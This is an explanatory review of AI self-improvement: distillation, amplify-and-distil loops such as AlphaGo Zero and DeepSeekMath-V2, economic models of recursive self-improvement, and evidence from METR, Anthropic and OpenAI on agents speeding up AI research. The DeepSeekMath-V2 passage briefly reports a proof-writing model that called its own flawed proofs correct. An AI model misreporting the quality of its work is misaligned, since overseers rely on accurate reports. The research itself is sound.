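If students regularly surpassed their teachers, each could be used to train a better successor, and models might keep improving without ever larger training runs. Some students do surpass their teachers, including one trained by Fang and colleagues. They found that in ordinary on-policy distillation, the student differs from its teacher 3.5 times as much on wording and formatting as on mathematics, so much of the training goes into copying style. In their method, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the student has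 already moved from its own pretrained version, and the teacher only determines which of those changes are reinforced. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on the six mathematics tests, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher and 65.7% for a student trained in the ordinary way.

The student still needed the teacher's signal during training. Without it, a smaller student's answers shrank to 13 tokens or fewer, and it scored zero on every test. The student that beat its teacher also needs more arithmetic per token despite being smaller, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. That student had trained specifically on mathematics problems, while the teacher is a general model.

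*Dr. OPD* (2026) also describes a small student that outperforms a larger teacher, after training that rewards correct answers as well as imitation. Imitation alone left a substantial gap. In both cases the student drew on something besides the teacher's judgement, either its own earlier training or a check on the answers, and any further round would need new input of that kind.

The student's existing abilities may also limit what distillation can achieve. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students before and after distillation in 27 combinations of method, model size and test. In all 27, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in a single attempt than the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. Similarly, Cheng's team found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from solving more reliably the problems a model could already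 solve occasionally.

### Compute and data for the next model

Students need less compute to run, so they can indirectly help to build the next teacher by freeing compute for research. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to uses other than serving users and training runs, which limits how much a student could free. Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute to serve users, and a student cuts that by 90%. The compute available for everything else rises from 60% to 96% of the total, a factor of 1.6. If all of it went into training, it would add about 2.5 points at the slope in the table. A second 90% cut would free less than 4% of the total, unless usage had grown in the meantime.

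Old models can also help train new ones. In one of Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a student with 8 billion by 1.8%, about as much as 30% more training text would have. Running the teacher adds about 16% to the computing power needed to train the student, so the same accuracy takes about a tenth less computing power than it would with more text. If that held for frontier models, the next teacher in the table would need nine times as much computing power as the last instead of ten. A larger saving would probably require training the student on something better than the old model's usual output, such as the best of many attempts at a problem.

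## Loops that amplify a model and then distil the result

A model can often do better than usual if it gets more time, several attempts, tools or the help of other copies. Researchers call this amplification. Ordinary distillation copies a teacher's usual work, but a developer can instead train the model to reach the amplified level without the extra help, then add the help again from the new starting point. The hope is that repeating this cycle many times can keep improving models without ever-larger pretraining runs.

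### Splitting questions among copies of a model

Paul Christiano developed iterated distillation and amplification for tasks that people cannot judge well enough to grade, such as setting economic policy. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person break a question into smaller ones, give each to a copy of the model and combine the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the copies answer at random, so the model learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it knows those answers, the person can use it to handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of people.

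One of the five test tasks shows where the exponential growth comes from. The model gets a table that maps each of 64 items to another, and must work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 moves. If the model can already follow 8 moves, a system that calls it twice can follow 16. Six doublings are enough to get from one move to 64.

The method learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The experiments are good evidence that such a loop can be stable without an outside check on its answers. But a short program did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers chose tasks with a known way to split them, so the experiments don't show that people can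 split real questions about policy or research in this way.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best example of a working loop comes from the board game Go, where the rules provide the check. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from its rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
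2. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, but also tries neglected ones. The moves it explores most are usually much better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself using this search.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winners of the games.
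5. If the new network, with search, wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, it takes over and plays the next games.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves play only slightly. But the rounds are short, and after 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. The table shows the ratings at the end of that run.

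| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the run ended in a plateau because the network could no longer get noticeably closer to the search's choices. Search was still a huge help at that point, since by the Elo formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

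A larger network can absorb more, but the gains are logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Connect Four and Pentago programs trained until they stopped improving had ratings proportional to the logarithm of their parameter count.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the returns to compute by using AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, to train about 200 networks to play Hex. The best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the program played perfectly. Each extra row on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

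Playing strength, unlike rating, grew roughly linearly with compute. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. These returns are far better than those in the scaling laws for text, but they don't compound. AlphaGo Zero's rounds within a run all used about the same amount of compute. If each round had made the next improvement larger, strength would have grown exponentially with the number of rounds. With linear returns, a program is only about ten times as strong after 1,000 rounds as after 100. This comparison applies a result from Hex to Go and ignores the start of training, when Jones's individual runs sped up before they flattened.

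### What a loop needs in order to compound

Ord suggests how the same method could work for a language model. A developer would let the model reason at great length, train a new model to give the resulting answers immediately, then repeat both steps with the new model. The process might plateau quickly, need ever more parameters or take too long per round. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord put the chance that exactly this process would work at perhaps 10%, but saw a substantial possibility that something like it could lead to explosive improvement. Such a process might also stall at the first step, or work only where answers are easy to check.

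Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express the gain from one round as a simple inequality:

gain in accuracy ≥ generation–verification gap − distillation error.

The generation–verification gap is how much accuracy would rise if the model kept only the answers that its checker approves. The distillation error is how much of that rise is lost in training. As Ord describes it, AlphaGo Zero plateaued while the gap was still large, because the error had grown to match it. A loop can also stop improving because the gap closes.

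For a loop to keep going, and for its gains to compound, four things have to hold:

- Amplification must still add something in every round, and training must capture it.
- Checking an answer must be cheaper than producing one, or the developer might as well produce better answers directly.
- Mistakes that get past the check must not build up from round to round.
- The cost of a round must not grow faster than the gain, as it does in ordinary scaling.

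Go meets the first three conditions unusually well, because the rules settle every game for free. Language models rarely have such a reliable check.

### Training on unchecked output

A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output usually gets worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Song and colleagues cite several studies of it. Sampling is part of the cause. If an expression appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. A successor trained only on those sentences cannot recover it. Over many rounds, rare material disappears and successors learn to imitate earlier models' mistakes.

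Keeping the original human text in every round stops rare material from disappearing altogether, and a reliable check removes many mistakes. Collapse is therefore a strong objection to unfiltered loops but a much weaker one to loops that train only on verified answers. Filtering can still reduce variety if the check rejects unusual correct answers.

### Training on checked answers

STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, trains on the solutions that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. Such methods are a form of expert iteration, in which the output of a slower, stronger version of a model is used to train the next version. AlphaGo Zero uses search as its expert, while STaR uses the known answers to select good attempts. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems works similarly, but it also makes failed attempts less likely.

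Song and colleagues had four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, repeatedly answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones they approved. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The models became more reliable on a single attempt, but they solved fewer of the problems when given many attempts at each.

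How much a model can gain in one round also depends on the task. On factual questions the gap was under one percentage point at every size tested, since a model that can't produce the right answer is not much better at recognising it. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained. A Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it approved were correct. These models date from 2024 or earlier and had only 512 tokens for each answer, so later reasoning models may be able to continue for more rounds.

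Newer methods gain more from each round. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) compares training a model on answers that pass its own check with applying the same check only when the model answers a question. Training gave better results in most settings, even though the trained model wrote only one answer per question. *LoOPSD* (2026) amplifies a model by running some of its layers more than once, trains the model to match the amplified version without the repeats, and searches again for layers worth repeating. It stops when the search finds no further gain or after a preset number of rounds.

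In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) amplified small Qwen3 models by showing them their previous solution, without telling them whether it was right, and asking them to solve the problem again. They then trained each model towards its own refined solutions, without using any known answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Parameters | Original model | Original with refinement | After training | After training, with refinement |
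|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

Refinement still helped after training, which is encouraging for a compounding loop. It added 8 points to the trained 8-billion-parameter model's score, compared with 6 for the original. The benefit also grew for the smallest model but shrank slightly for the middle one. The five competitions have only about 150 problems between them, so differences of a point or two mean little. Each model had also trained on the questions it was then tested on, though not on the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

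Wu and colleagues' mathematics suggests that the process has a limit. Suppose each refinement corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Accuracy settles at f/(f + b). If f is 20% and b is 5%, a model that starts at 60% goes to 65%, 69% and 72%, and never passes 80%. The researchers prove that, under idealised training, n updates make the model's first attempt as good as the original model's (n + 1)th. This training gets the model to the original limit sooner, but to raise the limit, a later round would have to make the model better at fixing mistakes or less likely to introduce them.

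### When the checker has to improve too

A checker that is good enough for one round may be too weak for the next. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 40% of its problems right, 86% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where the model gets only 5% right, the same checker accepts about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A loop that moves on to harder problems therefore needs a better checker, unless the one it has makes no mistakes.

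*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that trains the verifier along with the model. The model writes mathematical proofs, which can't be checked by final answer alone because many have no numerical answer and a wrong argument can reach the right number. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs, and the researchers trained the verifier to predict the grades. But the verifier could correctly predict a low grade while reporting flaws that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, which raised the average quality score of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

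The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs honestly, because it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. As its proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to spot. To label the new proofs, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each one and had the second model check any flaws it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct. The researchers then used these labels to improve the verifier for the next round. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with the experts' judgments.

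The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of inference compute, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and checking each proof 64 times. This is the strongest evidence here that a language model and its checker can improve each other. But the scores are for the final model, so they do not show whether later rounds added more or less than earlier ones. The method also needs more checking as the proofs get better, so each round tends to take more compute than the last.

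### New abilities or more reliable ones

A loop will soon stop improving a model if training only makes the model better at what it could already do. Many researchers suspect that this is all reinforcement learning achieves. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that the original model catches up with the one trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same trade-off that Cheng's team found, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training raised the model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, as many mathematics tests do, that drop is a single problem.

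*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. But it already succeeded on about a quarter of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. The study also found that much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

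Counting a problem as solved when any one of many attempts is right can overstate what the original model knows. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that gets one right answer in a thousand attempts may therefore have guessed it without finding a valid solution.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least for a while. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that the share of problems a trillion-parameter model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on single attempts kept rising. This suggests that training first widens the range of problems a model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range.

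The levelling off may occur because reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action once that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and that researchers can calculate the required number of groups before training. With 16 attempts per group, an action that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts succeeds in about 1.6% of groups. An action that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts succeeds in about 0.16% of groups, so learning it takes about ten times as much compute.

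Guidance from a teacher can get around this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model such guidance on a few problems that it always failed. Once some attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning could take over. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone. Training can therefore push a model past its original limits, but here the teacher supplied part of what the model learned.

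The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training depends on the difficulty of the task. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. This seems the most reasonable reading of the conflicting results.

In a loop, making a model more reliable at easy problems can also help it gain new abilities. Suppose a hard problem has three steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning will almost never have a success to reinforce. If training on single steps raises each to 50%, the model solves the whole problem once in eight attempts and can start learning from it. A test that allowed 1,024 attempts at each step would show no new ability, because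 the original model would nearly always get each step right at least once. Yet the harder problem now takes far fewer attempts to learn, and a loop needs gains of this kind to compound. The loss of variety works against this, because training may remove a rarely used method that a later problem needs.

### Finding harder problems

Such a loop also needs a steady supply of problems that are slightly too hard for the model. In Go, self-play supplies them automatically, because the network's opponent improves as the network does. A language model can write new problems for itself, but if it fails to solve one, the problem may be flawed rather than too hard.

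*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) checks that a generated problem is valid before counting a failure to solve it as a sign of difficulty. The clearest results came from integration, where a computer can check an answer exactly. The generated problems were hard even for stronger models, and training on them improved a model with 4 billion parameters. When researchers instead treated the most common answer as correct, some invalid problems got through. The method also worked for general mathematics, with a language model as a less reliable judge.

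## When AI research by AI would sustain itself

The loops in the previous section train a model on improved versions of its own answers. Models can also improve their successors indirectly, by helping people research better algorithms. Those algorithms make the next models more capable for the same compute, and those models help find even better algorithms. The statistician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow, because each discovery can also make the next one harder to find. They ask under what conditions progress would keep speeding up even if a developer hired nobody new and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

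### The growth model and its threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. Let A be the level of software, so that A doubles when better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, and let R be the research effort. Then, in suitable units,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the rate, and if λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

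When people do all the research, A grows at a steady rate only if R keeps growing. The rise in R^λ then exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling A doubles R, perhaps because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1, stays constant if the ratio is 1, and falls if the ratio is below 1. The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

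| λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the process long before that, so the formula is useful for predicting whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how far it goes. In the bottom row, progress fades even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

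### Flat scaling curves and scarce experiments

Research effort does not rise in step with A automatically. Better algorithms first have to make models more capable, and capability rises slowly with effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and multiply them. Progress accelerates by itself if

(λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1.

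The sublinear returns to compute enter at the last link. In this model, a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in training compute, and a tenfold increase in either adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. This return is logarithmic, but the middle link can offset it, much as rising value does in Altman's argument. If each point raises research effort by roughly 15%, 15 points multiply it about tenfold. A tenfold gain in A then leads to a tenfold gain in R, which is the proportional case in the table. Flat scaling curves therefore make the loop harder to sustain but don't rule it out.

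Scarce compute for experiments raises the bar further. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Suppose research effort combines labour L and experimental compute E as

R = L^a × E^(1−a).

If AI labour grows in proportion to A while E stays fixed, R grows only as A^a, so λ/β has to exceed 1/a. In a company that spends its money efficiently, a equals labour's share of research spending. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to another estimate in the same paper. If a is one third, λ/β has to exceed 3 instead of 1.

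The outlook is worse if labour cannot replace experiments at all beyond some point. Let R be the harmonic mean of L and E, both starting at 1. With E unchanged, ten times the labour raises R to 1.8, and a thousand times raises it to just under its limit of 2. With such a limit and any β above zero, progress slows however clever the AI researchers are, unless someone buys more chips. Economists do not know which of these formulas is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimates of how easily labour and experiments replace each other were inconclusive.

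Better algorithms may ease the compute constraint by reducing how much compute each experiment needs. If training a test model takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This helps only when small tests predict the results of large runs. Small tests would not have shown the full value of the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale.

A developer can also get past the constraint by using revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this spending, which could make capability accelerate even if algorithms didn't improve. They expect such loops to be slower than the one through research.

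The loop can also run for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times more efficient cuts the total compute by a factor of 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it by a factor of 2. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts of growth like this, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

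### Estimates of the ratio

Most historical evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find, so β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in software and AI. Progress in these fields would not accelerate without help from something like AI researchers.

The ratio λ/β is easier to measure than either number alone. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. They take the tripling of A from the 2024 estimate by Ho's team. They also list lower estimates by Gundlach's team, a slightly higher one by Whitfill's and a much higher one that Ho published in 2026. The table shows the ratio for each of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

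| Yearly growth in A | What it covers | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all methods | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | all methods | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 15% in the middle row with a rough estimate of what AI has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies did not show that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling A would raise research effort by about half, which is too little to sustain the acceleration.

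This conclusion could easily change with the estimates behind it. If A has really grown tenfold a year, the threshold is 7%, and the loop passed it some time ago. On the other hand, a fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and faster typing or coding is only part of research. R may also have grown much faster than assumed, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

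An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point, above the threshold in the middle row. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a July note for METR on an earlier version of the paper, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

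### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

One way to measure that link is to give AI agents a research problem that people have already worked on for years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as they can. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) describes how 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up over 77 records. At least one method they invented, the Muon optimizer, was later used to train much larger models.

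Much of the gain came from catching up with existing research. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. AI agents share credit with people for four of the records. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, though one agent found a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them.

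METR then compared agents with people by cost. It interviewed two leading contributors, used a language model to estimate the rest, and concluded that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it would achieve the same improvement as people. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

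METR gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when checked again, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of that speedup. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if a 1% speedup by people is assumed to cost $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is assumed to cost $10,000. Whatever the assumed cost, the agents added little to a project that had taken people about 1,650 hours.

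As the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the human labour needed for each further 1% improvement stayed about the same. This implies that β was near zero over one doubling of A, and if β is zero, even weak feedback is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers the contributors read, and ideas may be getting harder to find in that work.

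Newer agents do better, at least on a related contest. On the speedrun's optimizer track, contestants may change only the rule for adjusting the model, its schedule, the starting values and some settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 cut the human baseline of 2,990 steps to 2,930. The human record later fell to 2,600. In a wider comparison by Prime Intellect, agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. Opus 4.8 reached 3,018, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. This is a large improvement between models, but matching results that people have already achieved is easier than setting a new record, especially if some of their ideas were in the training data.

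Agents also use compute differently from people. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. In METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. Prime Intellect's agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. If agents make up for weaker judgement by testing more ideas, a shortage of chips will limit them sooner than it limited people. A test takes minutes at this scale, but a full test of a frontier model can cost millions of dollars.

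### Anthropic's doubled pace

Unlike the speedrun, which covers one small part of AI development, METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a whole company. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, scores for unreleased models, and staff surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews.

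Their main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, that means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

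METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the index alone would suggest. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One could be that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests.

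Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. The public evidence for the 80% is therefore METR's judgement, though METR had unusually good access and received no payment from the company.

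Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls in October. Users of the newest internal model said they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if a person's output did rise 12-fold, the company would not become 12 times faster, because experiments, chips and decisions do not speed up with it.

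A doubled pace does not show that the loop has passed its threshold. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and research effort is tripling each year, when a new tool doubles that effort once and then never improves. The growth rate of A doubles at first, but because the easier ideas run out sooner, it falls to 1.4 times the old rate after six months, 1.2 times after a year and eventually back to the old rate. Software ends up twice as good as it would have been without the tool. The doubled pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing. AI would sustain the acceleration by itself only if it raised the pace further while staff and chips stayed fixed, but Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year.

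METR looked for limits to the speed-up and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the current one.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% between March and October on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, so the agents improved more on the tasks they had been worse at. OpenAI warns that some of the change may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

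Success also varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. This unevenness limits the total speed-up. If agents did 80% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

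The most striking growth is in how much researchers use the agents. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure effort rather than results. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that agents produced more than three days of research output for each human day, but the underlying number counted the hours agents had run.

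OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten would then consider itself as productive with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, which implies that agents make each person's work about 1.7 times as valuable. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute, which implies that having agents is worth as much as having about 1.4 times the compute. Both answers are opinions, but they give a better idea of what agents are worth because staff had to weigh agents against something they value. The implied gains are far below the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's polls.

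So far, capability has risen much more slowly than the use of agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year in an Epoch AI estimate that starts in late 2024, but Epoch AI has also estimated 16.6 points a year, which would mean no acceleration. Research takes months to affect a finished model, so the agents' work since the summer may not yet be reflected in these scores.

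People still supply most of the central ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all of the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, they said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to a person. If finding ideas is the part of research that is hard to automate, these interviews may be a better early sign of acceleration than success rates on short tasks.

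### Forecasts

In the essay in which OpenAI published its loss series, Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could suddenly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining, conceivably as soon as 2027. Pachocki argues by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year before one of them began to solve many in quick succession. Deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, so a model that can find such insights in mathematics may find them in deep learning too.

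The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but testing an idea about pretraining takes experiments, which may be expensive. Pachocki acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments. The scaling curve would also limit how much even a real avalanche of discoveries improved the models. Ten separate discoveries that each cut the compute needed by 30% would together reduce it by a factor of 35. At 15 ECI points per tenfold gain, that would add about 23 points, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace. This would be a large jump, but progress would become self-sustaining only if the improved models then found the next ten discoveries as easily.

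Faster AI research would not necessarily bring faster progress in every field. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and optimising its own training, but slowly at work that nobody can check automatically. Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, for example if an AI researcher discovered how to make models learn new jobs from very few examples.

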